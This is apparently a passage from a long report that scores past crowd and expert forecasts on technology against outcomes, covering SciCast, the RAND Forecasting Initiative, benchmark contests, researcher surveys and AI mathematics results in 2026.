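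| When will an exascale supercomputer appear on the Top500 list? | Published industry goal | June 2022 |
| When will someone demonstrate a working graphene nano-antenna? | Laboratory result with no schedule | Unconfirmed |

The one surviving forecast, on Amazon's drone deliveries, stood at slightly more than 50% in January 2014. In December 2016 Amazon flew a parcel to a customer near Cambridge, England, as part of a small trial, so under the question's wording the answer is Yes and the forecast's Brier score is about 0.24. But George Mason University had described the question as being about commercial delivery. Amazon did not start regular drone deliveries to American customers until late 2022, so on that reading the answer is No and the score is about 0.26. The forecast was uninformative on either reading. The university pointed out that any forecaster could write a question on upcoming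 FAA rules and link it to Amazon's, as in the invented example above. But the 2016 flight took place outside the FAA's jurisdiction, so the link would have carried little information about it.

The Google Glass question had a different weakness. It was worded as if Google would certainly release a consumer version, leaving only the price to forecast. Google stopped selling the $1,500 trial version in January 2015 and never released a consumer one. A forecaster who expected no consumer release would have had no obvious way to express that as a price.

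DARPA had already started the second phase of Mobile Hotspots, a project to give troops fast communications through relays on drones. The open question was whether the contractors would finish on time. Forecasts like this are useful to a programme manager, but everyone involved already knew what technology was being developed.

The question about a graphene antenna is the only one in the table whose answer depended on an unscheduled laboratory result. Researchers at Georgia Tech had designed an antenna from graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, that was small enough to connect microscopic devices, but they had not yet built it. Even in this case, a question-writer could ask about the idea only after a scientist had published it.

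### How many questions could have registered a shock?

No published list sorts all 1,200 questions by type, but the wording of 35 is available from IARPA, IEEE Spectrum, Laskey and Sun's paper, and an invitation that SciCast sent to a mailing list. These 35 are not a random sample, because each source chose examples for its own purpose. If anything, IARPA and IEEE Spectrum would have picked the more exciting ones.

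Six of the 35 questions concern when a technology would arrive, so a very early arrival could have shown up as a surprise. Five of those six were about goals that companies or agencies had already announced, such as the exascale computer and the first car with vehicle-to-vehicle communication. Only the question about the graphene antenna was not. Where the outcome is known, the surprise was usually delay or failure. Nobody won the lunar prize, and Google and Facebook had both given up on their solar-powered internet drones by 2018.

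A yes-or-no question with a threshold can also hide how large a change is. IEEE Spectrum lists a question on whether the United States or China would have 10 gigawatts of large solar plants by the end of 2015. By then China alone had about 37 gigawatts, according to its government. The answer would also have been Yes at 10.1 gigawatts, so a reader could not have learned from a correct forecast how fast China was building.

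Some of the remaining questions were about unknown quantities. In SciCast's *Can you predict the degree of consistency of NIPS reviewers?* (2014), users estimated how often two separate panels at a leading machine learning conference would disagree about accepting a paper. The conference had sent 10% of its submitted papers to both panels. On 8 December 2014, the organisers announced that the panels had disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, about 26%. The question was a good use of a crowd and had a clear answer within weeks, but it was about something that had already happened.

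### The questions that nobody scored

Twardy's accuracy figures cover 619 of SciCast's 1,200 questions. SciCast ran for 18 months, so any question that closed in that time was short-term. Like ACE's figures, Twardy's therefore measure only short-term forecasting, although SciCast's users also forecast events several years away. Amazon's drone flight came 18 months after the funding ended, and the exascale computer came seven years after.

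The market's short life may also have weakened its long-range forecasts while it was running. A bet on an event in 2017 tied up a user's points and could not be settled until then, so anyone who expected the project to close in 2015 could gain only if the price moved before it closed. The market maker released points that a user was certain to get back, for example after buying both Yes and No on the same question, but this did not help someone who simply believed that an event would happen.

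The team hoped to reopen SciCast with a new sponsor in autumn 2015 but couldn't. By 2018 only a demonstration site remained, which still had many of the old questions. Most of the long-term questions now have answers. If George Mason or IARPA still holds the prices from June 2015, scoring them would take little work and would yield a rare set of crowd forecasts about technology made two to seven years ahead.

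## What does the record of Foretell, INFER and the RAND platform show on AI and chips?

Most of SciCast's forecasts are not public, but those from the platform that Georgetown University opened five years later are easy to check. That platform became the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which left a permanent archive when it closed. The archive lists 3,433 forecasters, who made 200,901 forecasts and gave reasons for most of them. The platform published 409 questions and scored 298 of them. It received about 490 forecasts per published question, more than four times SciCast's figure.

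### Three owners

The platform began in 2020 as Foretell, a pilot project of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It was meant to inform policymakers, but it presumably started on philanthropic money, because CSET's funding came mainly from Open Philanthropy, a private foundation now called Coefficient Giving.

Foretell then moved to the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security, a centre that works for the Defense Department, and became INFER. INFER (2023) described itself as the largest running forecasting effort in support of the US government. RAND and Cultivate Labs, the company that had built the software, took over in February 2024. *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024) lists 32,565 forecasts on 124 questions for that year. It mentions government sponsors but does not name them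 or give amounts, so the government's share of the cost is unclear for the RAND years.

### From a scenario to a question cluster

A question cluster is a set of short-term measurable questions chosen to show which long-term scenario is coming about. Philip Tetlock, of the Good Judgment Project, had proposed question clusters because questions precise enough to score are usually too narrow to matter much. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, tried a simplified version on Foretell.

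They started with two uncertainties about 2025, whether tensions between the United States and China would rise or fall and whether the AI industry would boom or decline. Two uncertainties give four combinations. CSET dropped one (falling tensions with a declining industry) after experts called it unlikely, and named the rest:

- *Tense Economic-Security Balance*: tensions rise while AI booms, and the Pentagon and the AI companies are deeply divided.
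- *Virtually Integrated*: tensions ease while AI booms, with a remote and global workforce.
- *Domestic & Securitized*: tensions rise, the economy weakens, and the AI industry relies more on defence money.

Nobody can score a forecast about "tensions", so the team broke each scenario into predictors, the trends that would come before it, and found measurable quantities for each. For rising tensions they used US-China trade, American visas for Chinese people of extraordinary ability, the share of Americans with an unfavourable view of China, and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace. Foretell's roughly 1,000 users, mostly graduate students, saw the past values and forecast the next ones.

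The team then compared the crowd forecast with a projection of the past trend:

trend departure = (crowd forecast − trend projection) / width of the projection's 95% confidence interval

Dividing the gap between a value and its projection by the width of the projection's interval makes steady and erratic series comparable. Trade in 2019 was $560 billion, $109 billion below its projection, and the interval was $71 billion wide, so the departure was 1.5. For 2021 the crowd forecast $505 billion, $142 billion below the projection, but the interval had widened to $156 billion, so the departure was only 0.9. The four measures of tension had departures of 0.9, 1.1, 0.5 and 0, an average of 0.6. Defence spending on AI research was also above trend, by 0.2. Page and colleagues concluded that the two scenarios with rising tensions were the most likely, because both include these changes.

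That conclusion depended on how one read the table. The largest departure by far, 5.2, was in remote jobs for software engineers, and it favoured *Virtually Integrated*. If one averages the predictors for each scenario, as the team averaged the measures for each predictor, *Virtually Integrated* comes first at about 0.9, with *Tense Economic-Security Balance* at 0.3 and *Domestic & Securitized* at −0.9. Page and colleagues sensibly declined to average at this level because they had too few measures, but this left the ranking of scenarios, which a policymaker would want, to their own judgement.

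US trade in goods with China reached about $657 billion in 2021, according to the US Census Bureau. The crowd's forecast from October 2020 was about $150 billion too low, while the trend projection was within about $10 billion. The method treats a departure from trend as a signal that analysts should reconsider their assumptions, and here the signal was a false alarm. This is only one measure, though, and users were forecasting during a pandemic.

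By 2025 the AI industry was booming and US–China tensions were high, which fits *Tense Economic-Security Balance*, one of the two scenarios CSET had ranked highest. The deep divisions with the Pentagon that the scenario described were harder to find that year, when the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies.

The choice of measures was a bigger limitation for early warning about AI. Foretell tracked the AI industry through big technology companies' revenue, private fundraising and machine learning job postings, none of which measures what AI systems can do. OpenAI released GPT-3, a much more capable language model than its predecessors, four months before the brief came out, but a jump like that would affect these figures only after investors and employers reacted to it.

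CSET again used a cluster to study relations between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley, a subject on which its experts disagreed. One aim was to record what people expected, so that they would be more likely to notice a surprise. Foretell also started a cluster on the semiconductor industry, and several of its questions now have answers.

### Ten questions on chips, AI and quantum computing

The questions in this table came from topic searches of the archive, so they are not a random sample of the 298 questions. The archive gives the final crowd forecast as a number but shows earlier ones only as a line on a chart. The table therefore shows how much of the forecast period was left when forecasting stopped, as a rough guide to how hard the final forecast was.

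| Question | Time remaining | Final crowd forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's share of the top five chip-equipment makers' revenue in 2021 | 8 months | 44% on 25–30% | 25–30% |
| How many of five Chinese chipmakers would face new US export controls in 2021 | 9 months | 64% on none | None |
| Would Shanghai Micro Electronics list a new lithography machine in 2022? | 2 months | 3% | No |
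| Price of a semiconductor fund on 6 May 2022 | None | 66% on below $240 | Below $240 |
| Chips made in China in 2022 | None | 91% on 300–400 billion | 300–400 billion |
| China's imports of chip-making equipment in 2022 | None | 53% on $35–45 billion | $35–45 billion |
| Would IBM offer access to a 1,000-qubit quantum computer by the end of 2023? | None | 1% | No |
| Would OpenAI release GPT-5 in 2023? | None | 2% | No |
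| Share of world chip revenue from the Americas in 2024 | None | 99% on 28% or more | 28% or more |
| Would a Chinese language model rank in the top three within 12 months of October 2024? | Stopped when it happened | 30% | Yes, in January 2025 |

The crowd rated the actual outcome as most likely in nine of the ten cases. The exception is the only question in the table where AI advanced faster than most forecasters expected.

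The archive also has a question on which companies would start volume production of 3-nanometre chips by September 2023. RAND Forecasting Initiative shows final forecasts of 0% for Samsung and TSMC, although both had announced production in 2022. The 84 forecasters would hardly have ruled out something already in the news. The zeros are probably an error in the archive, so the table omits this question.

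The two questions that closed in April 2021 are the best tests of foresight here. On China's share of equipment revenue, the crowd spread its forecast over five ranges and gave 44% to the right one. That forecast scored 0.43 on Brier's original scale, where 0 is perfect, and giving every range 20% would have scored 0.80. The forecast on export controls scored 0.20, compared with 0.67 for equal guesses, but a forecast that nothing would change, made with certainty, would have scored 0.

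The crowd was right about 2021, when nothing changed, but its forecast gave no indication of the larger change that followed. In October 2022 the United States imposed sweeping controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and in December it blacklisted Yangtze Memory, one of the five companies in the question.

Strict resolution criteria also kept real progress out of the record. When the quantum question opened in October 2022, IBM's largest available machine had 127 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In December 2023 IBM unveiled Condor, a 1,121-qubit processor. The question counted only machines that customers could use under IBM's access plans. Those plans did not include Condor, so the answer was No and the 1% forecast was a good one. The question-writers had foreseen this case and explained it in the rules, but somebody watching for advances in quantum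 hardware would still have wanted to know about Condor.

Wide ranges can have the same effect. The crowd gave 91% to a range for Chinese chip production that ran from a 17% fall to an 11% rise on the previous year. Output fell to about 324 billion units after growing by a third in 2021, but the crowd could have given that range 91% without expecting a fall. For the Americas' share of chip revenue, the top range was "28% or more", and the crowd gave it 99%. The share rose from 25.5% to about 31% in a single year as AI companies bought chips, but the forecast doesn't show how large a rise the crowd expected.

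### Late forecasts flatter the record

Six of the ten final forecasts in the table were made at the end of the period they covered, when forecasting was much easier. The 2% forecast that OpenAI would release GPT-5 dates from the last day of 2023, when the company had hours left to do so. By the time the question on Chinese chip production closed, the government had published monthly figures for nearly the whole year.

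In May 2025, the crowd forecast on the RAND Forecasting Initiative gave a 55% chance of new or expanded US export controls on AI chips, cloud computing or models that year. In December, with three weeks left, it gave 10%. If no such controls arrived, the May forecast earns a Brier score of 0.30 and the December forecast 0.01. If they did, the scores are 0.20 and 0.81. A government planning its year would have needed the May forecast, which an archive user who looks only at the final figure would miss.

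The platform's scoring reduced this problem because it counted forecasts day by day. But its leaderboards use a relative Brier score, which compares each person with the rest of the crowd (negative is better). RAND reported that its 50 "Pro Forecasters", selected for their records, outperformed the crowd on this measure throughout 2024. Relative scores are good for finding talented forecasters, but they can't show whether the crowd as a whole was useful, because everyone scores zero if everyone misses a jump by the same margin.

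### Which questions could have caught a jump in AI?

Many of the platform's questions filed under AI could not capture a sudden advance in the technology. Foretell asked how many American AI papers would have a Chinese co-author, how many visas the big technology companies would get, and what share of corporate press releases about AI would mention ethics. In 2022 INFER asked about the ethnic make-up of new American PhDs in AI. These quantities matter for competition between countries, but a laboratory breakthrough would barely change them before the questions closed.

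Some later questions were closer to the technology but concerned its use. INFER asked whether Meta's 2023 reports on online threats would indicate that someone might have used a language model in an influence operation, and whether a song with AI-generated vocals would pass 10 million streams on Spotify before June 2024. The RAND Forecasting Initiative lists the song question as ending in September 2023, nearly nine months early. When a question of this kind ends early, it usually means the event happened.

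The GPT-5 question could have detected a sudden advance if OpenAI had named the new model GPT-5. OpenAI had taken almost three years to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so releasing a successor in the same year as GPT-4 would have been very fast. But the criteria excluded updates such as a GPT-4.5, however capable. They also set no minimum performance, so a disappointing GPT-5 would have counted. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

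The best case in the archive is a question that opened on 7 October 2024 and asked whether a Chinese language model would reach the top three on Chatbot Arena within 12 months. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers, and American companies held the top places at the time. The crowd put the probability at 27% on 31 October. By 23 November the RAND Forecasting Initiative put it at 24%, although three days earlier the Chinese company DeepSeek had previewed its R1 model and reported that it matched OpenAI's best reasoning model on mathematics tests. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and three days later it ranked third. The following Monday, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value.

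The final forecast of 30% earns a Brier score of 0.49, and the November one 0.58. Both are worse than always forecasting 50%, but better than a forecast of no change, which would have scored 1. An official who read in November that there was a one-in-four chance of a Chinese model in the top three had a usable warning two months ahead, if they thought those odds worth preparing for. The question-writers also deserve some credit. They listed Alibaba, 01.AI and Zhipu AI as examples of Chinese developers, but their wording covered any Chinese organisation and so included DeepSeek.

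Even this question measured which developer was ahead, not how capable the models were. The ranking might have stayed the same if every developer had improved tenfold. Forecasts of scores on fixed tests come closer to measuring capability, but the best-known ones come from other projects.

### Britain's Cosmic Bazaar

The British government opened a forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) reports that in its first year 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts. About 200 people took part regularly each month, with 30 to 40 questions open at a time. Participants included diplomats, police officers and spies, but could use only public information. Questions ranged from a Chinese invasion of Taiwan to the extent of Arctic sea ice.

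By February 2023 it had 2,000 forecasters, and that month it agreed with INFER to ask both crowds the same questions about biofuels, artificial intelligence and the future of the internet. Each platform ran the questions separately, and the two teams planned to compare the results and look for early warnings.

This design was promising because government staff and the public would answer the same questions from the same kind of information. Any difference in accuracy would have come from the people and the way each platform worked, whereas the earlier American comparison of analysts with volunteers also involved secret information. But RAND Forecasting Initiative's *INFER x Cosmic Bazaar Collaboration*, the scoreboard for these questions, ranks INFER's users only against one another. Its leaders each forecast six questions, and no one else in its top 20 forecast more. Six questions would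 be too few to show which crowd was more accurate unless one of them did very badly.

### A panel against the crowd on Chinese lithography

RAND ran a comparison of a different kind on lithography, the use of light to print circuits on silicon. China depends on foreign machines for this step, and American export controls target them. In autumn 2024 Ying Yi Dang, a technology fellow at RAND, worked with the platform on two questions, which RAND Forecasting Initiative published with these thresholds:

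| Machine | What would count | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ultraviolet with immersion, where light passes through water to print finer detail | A Chinese organisation produces one that handles at least 140 wafers an hour | Before 1 January 2026 |
| Extreme ultraviolet, which uses a much shorter wavelength for the most advanced chips | A Chinese organisation produces or sells one that handles at least 90 wafers an hour | Before 1 January 2030 |

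The wafer rates distinguish a machine a factory could use from a laboratory prototype. Shanghai Micro Electronics, the leading Chinese manufacturer, was selling machines for 90-nanometre chips in 2022, far behind the state of the art. Dang asked forecasters to consider several ways China might catch up, including its own research, joint ventures, hiring engineers from abroad, copying existing machines and theft. The crowd could forecast until 30 November 2024, 13 months before the first deadline and just over five years before the second. The platform did not score the questions because the researchers wanted a longer horizon than its seasons allowed.

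RAND also put the problem to a Delphi panel of experts and published the results in May 2026 in *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap*. According to a summary by ThinkTankWeekly (2026), the panel was slightly more accurate than the crowd, and the two groups identified similar factors. The panel put more weight on how little time China had.

When RAND published the comparison, the 2030 deadline was still more than three years away, so any ranking by accuracy must have rested mainly on the 2026 question. One yes-or-no question provides very little evidence about which method is better. Suppose, as an invented example, that a panel gives an event 5%, a crowd gives it 10%, and the event does not happen. The panel gets the better (lower) Brier score, 0.0025 against 0.01. But if the true chance was exactly 10%, the panel would have won nine times out of ten. The outcome was only about 1.06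 times as likely under the panel's forecast as under the crowd's (0.95 against 0.90).

More questions would help, but only slowly. If the true chance were 5% each time, it would typically take about 180 independent questions like this one for the results to favour the panel by 20 to 1. The platform scored 298 questions in total, across all subjects. Lithography questions are also not independent, since a country that cannot build the older type of machine is unlikely to build the newer one.

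## Did forecasters see the jump in AI capabilities coming?

Government platforms asked few questions about what AI systems could do. Even the RAND platform's best AI question measured only whose models were ahead. Most of the evidence comes from tournaments and surveys that foundations paid for, mainly Open Philanthropy. Many of their questions are about benchmarks (standard sets of test problems for AI systems) because anyone can check a published score.

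### The MATH and MMLU contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a site that pays forecasters for accuracy. The contest covered four benchmarks. The two best known are MATH, which uses problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, which uses multiple-choice exam questions from school to professional level. Forecasters gave a probability distribution for the best score that any AI system would reach by 30 June in each of the next four years. Each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes.

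Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the crowd's forecasts for June 2022 with the results. The crowd expected the best score on the MATH benchmark to rise from 6.9% to 12.7%, but it rose to 50.3%. On MMLU, the crowd expected 57.1%, and the best system scored 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the crowd's forecast distributions. The crowd had not expected a MATH score above 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly bold.

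The 50.3% came from Minerva, a model Google happened to announce on the day the question resolved. If Google had waited until 1 July, the best score would have been about 7%, and the crowd's 12.7% would have been slightly too high. The size of the error in any one year therefore depends a good deal on the date the question resolves. But the crowd was about three years late on MATH whichever date is used.

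These forecasters may have been poor, or Hypermind's software may have forced them into narrow forecasts by limiting how wide a distribution could be. To check, Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 for a MATH forecast without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026, but Minerva reached that score in 2022. Steinhardt had expected slower progress than the Hypermind crowd did, and he thought most machine learning researchers would have expected even slower progress.

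The next year's forecasts were better. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt reports that the Metaculus crowd's forecasts and his own, both from July 2022, came close to the scores of June 2023. Hypermind's crowd missed MMLU badly again. Forecasters could already see Minerva's result in July 2022, so the good ones had learned from the jump. That is useful to a government, but much less useful than predicting the jump.

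### The Metaculus tournament

Open Philanthropy had already commissioned a broader set of questions from Metaculus in 2019. They covered benchmark scores, computing power, the number of papers in particular fields, and economic measures such as the market value of technology companies. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 questions, out of 111, that had clear answers by June 2023.

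Over all 69 questions, the forecasts showed no bias, but only because the crowd's underestimates of benchmark progress offset its overestimates of growth in computing power and in numbers of papers. Its economic forecasts were also slightly high, though chance could explain that. Prieto doubts that all of these measures track AI. For instance, the supercomputers in the Top500 ranking mostly run scientific simulations.

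The forecasts were not very accurate either, despite cash prizes. Metaculus gives a score of 0 on these questions to a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the whole range, and higher scores are better. The crowd averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on the site, and did worse than the even spread on about 30% of the questions.

### Superforecasters against AI experts

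The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the best-known comparison of the two groups. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran it from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and rewarded them both for accuracy and for persuading each other. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened in AI:

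| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave these four outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but they also thought all of them unlikely. On the Olympiad question, the experts' forecast earns a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' 0.95, both far worse than a 50% forecast would have earned. The four results are closer to one test than to four, because they all came from the same rapid improvement in language models, and anyone who underrated it would have missed every one.

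Part of the experts' lead may come from having read the news sooner. Google's Minerva model appeared at about the time the first forecasts were due. Steinhardt notes that the superforecasters' first forecast for MATH gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55% in 2024, even though Minerva had already reached 50%. They raised that estimate later in the tournament.

Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, because the experts' advantage on AI did not extend to other subjects.

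### What AI researchers expected

A survey reaches many more specialists than a tournament but requires much less work from each. In 2016 AI Impacts asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, from writing a school history essay to folding laundry. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the median dates in 2023 and found them unbiased. Six milestones came earlier than forecast, six came later, and the history essay milestone came in the forecast year.

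AI Impacts repeated the survey in summer 2022 with about 740 researchers, most of them new. This time nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. ChatGPT reached five of them about three months after the survey closed, though the median forecasts had put them four to ten years away.

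Some forecasts gave future dates for things AI had already done. The researchers surveyed in 2022, for example, expected a program to beat poker champions in 2027, but one had done so in 2019. Alexander suspects that people answer such questions with a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as a few for an easy task and decades for a hard one, regardless of when they are asked. The median milestone moved three years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, half as far as it would have if researchers had always given the same number of years. If Alexander is right, the 2016 survey's accuracy was partly luck.

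### Forecasts since 2024

The website AI Digest ran a survey at the turn of 2025 that attracted 421 people, most of them early in AI careers. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

| Measure | Level when asked | Median forecast | Result |
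|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
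| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasts look good on benchmarks, but some were made after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24% while the survey was open. FrontierMath forecasts made before the announcement were about 30% too low, and those made afterwards were about 10% too high. The error in the earlier forecasts is the better guide to how well people foresee a jump.

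Forecasts for Cybench were too low because many respondents assumed that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high, although the reasoning was sound. Respondents noted that companies were working hard on that benchmark and that scores usually climb quickly once they pass the middle of the range.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a monthly survey called LEAP, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel includes 339 experts, and superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2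 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed. That figure is noisy because the model solved five of only 15 problems, but the score still came about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

Another LEAP question used a measure from the evaluation group METR, the length of software task that an AI system can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long the task would take a human expert. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both experts and superforecasters expected this length to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed in May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model.

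Todd (2026) scored more of these forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd, a LEAP panellist, had argued in 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility. Todd forecast that AI systems would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel forecast. They had reached 94% by September.

### Did anyone foresee the mathematics of 2026?

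On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. Independent mathematicians verified the proof by computer the next day (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

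Several forecasts covered such an event, and nearly all gave dates that were much too late. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers in which the median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054.

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked its panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that many people with low forecasts pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. That rate, about 4% a year, implies a 9% chance of another solution by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030. The panel's median forecasts for those two dates were therefore within one percentage point of the chance based on the historical rate alone.

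The median also doesn't show how much the experts disagreed. A quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. People with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind, who thought his company was a year or a year and a half from solving one of the problems. His timing was nearly right, though a rival solved one first. Some low forecasts were based on the Clay Institute's rule that it waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, which several panellists thought ruled out 2027 whatever AI could do.

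Forecasts on public sites were much the same. In November 2025, the Metaculus page *Next Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI* (isinlor, 2020) showed a median of June 2035 for AI solving one of the problems on its own. The question's own page, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (Metaculus, 2024), has also shown a median of December 2035, with a 26.5% chance before 2030. Only about 20 people had forecast, and the question required publication in a peer-reviewed journal. The boldest of these forecasts was only a 27% chance by the end of 2027, on *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI* at the play-money site Manifold.

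The Riemann forecasts are harder to excuse, because by then OpenAI had solved Navier–Stokes and posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an AI model. Häggström (2026) reports in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that the central estimate on Metaculus was 2035 just days before Alpöge's announcement, and that a month earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the Metaculus estimate was still in the 2040s in July. He cautions that many users never update old forecasts, so the crowd's real opinion was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026. Afterwards, the price of a contract on someone settling P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% in about a week, which Mowshowitz considers an overreaction.

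Forecasters with a close interest in the subject were only somewhat better. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who had come third in the AI Digest survey, gave about a 20% chance that AI would write a paper fit for a top mathematics journal that year. In August she judged in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that AI had done the mathematics, though perhaps not the writing. That month the mathematician Daniel Litt conceded a similar bet he had made in 2025, as Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* recounts.

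### Where forecasters expected too much

Forecasters have also overestimated AI progress by wide margins. Prieto found that when the Metaculus crowd was too optimistic, the true value fell in the lowest tenth of the crowd's distribution more often than anywhere else below the middle. In Steinhardt's contest, AI systems' resistance to images altered to fool them improved more slowly than the crowd expected, while performance on the other three benchmarks improved faster. In 2016, AI researchers expected machines to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but in 2023 Alexander still could not count that milestone as met.

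The Persuasion Tournament's participants were far too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while experts, who had been more accurate than superforecasters on AI, expected 0.60 million. The actual total was 0.01 million.

Those who expect the fastest AI progress have overshot too. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, describes AI that automates its own research within a few years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimate that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. Both work at the AI Futures Project, but their estimate is unfavorable to their own scenario.

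By contrast, forecasters mostly underestimated AI revenue and adoption. Even the AI Digest respondents, who were among the most bullish people on AI, underestimated revenue by almost half. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. LEAP's panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd puts the actual figure at 5.7%. But most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now.

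Forecasts of harm have a mixed record. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings in 2025. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity and 65% for models acting autonomously, and OpenAI raised both. Respondents gave only a 30% chance for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but OpenAI raised that rating too. OpenAI dropped the fourth category, persuasion, in April, so nobody can score that forecast. Public worry about AI grew much less than respondents expected.

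### Why the benchmark forecasts were low

Predicting little change usually works well. Over the Persuasion Tournament's 38 questions, a simple rule that nothing changes did at least as well as the typical individual participant. But this approach fails on the few questions where something changes abruptly, as it did when the LEAP panel forecast AI mathematics from the history of human mathematics.

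Forecasters probably lost more accuracy by failing to extend trends. A rule that projected the past trend matched or beat individual participants in that tournament, and even the group median did not clearly beat it. Todd made a related mistake by treating benchmark scores as if they rose in equal steps. When AI improves at a steady exponential rate, a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as long as one from 10% to 20%, so fast progress is easy to miss while scores are low.

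But a trend line would not have predicted Minerva's score on MATH. The benchmark was months old in August 2021, and its creators had found that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew. They expected large gains to need new methods, and a forecaster would have had to guess when those would arrive. Extrapolation can also overshoot. After o3, the Epoch AI analyst who wrote up the AI Digest survey expected FrontierMath scores to pass 50% comfortably by the end of 2025, but they reached only 41%.

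Overly narrow distributions were a smaller problem. Eli Lifland, who forecast in the Hypermind contest, complained that it limited how wide his distributions could be, but he thought the MATH result would very probably have fallen above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Respondents to the AI Digest survey could add ranges meant to contain the answer 80% of the time. For each benchmark, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained it, but for revenue only 58% did. Most people knew roughly how uncertain they were about benchmarks, but many centred their forecasts in the wrong place.

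The Persuasion Tournament's table makes the case for more specialists look stronger than it is. Researchers did badly in the 2022 survey, and by 2026 LEAP's superforecasters expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks in 2028, while its experts expected this in 2030. Steinhardt thinks experts do better when they make formal forecasts and are rewarded for accuracy, as in the tournament, than when they give offhand opinions. Experts who volunteer for such forecasts may also be better informed than their colleagues.

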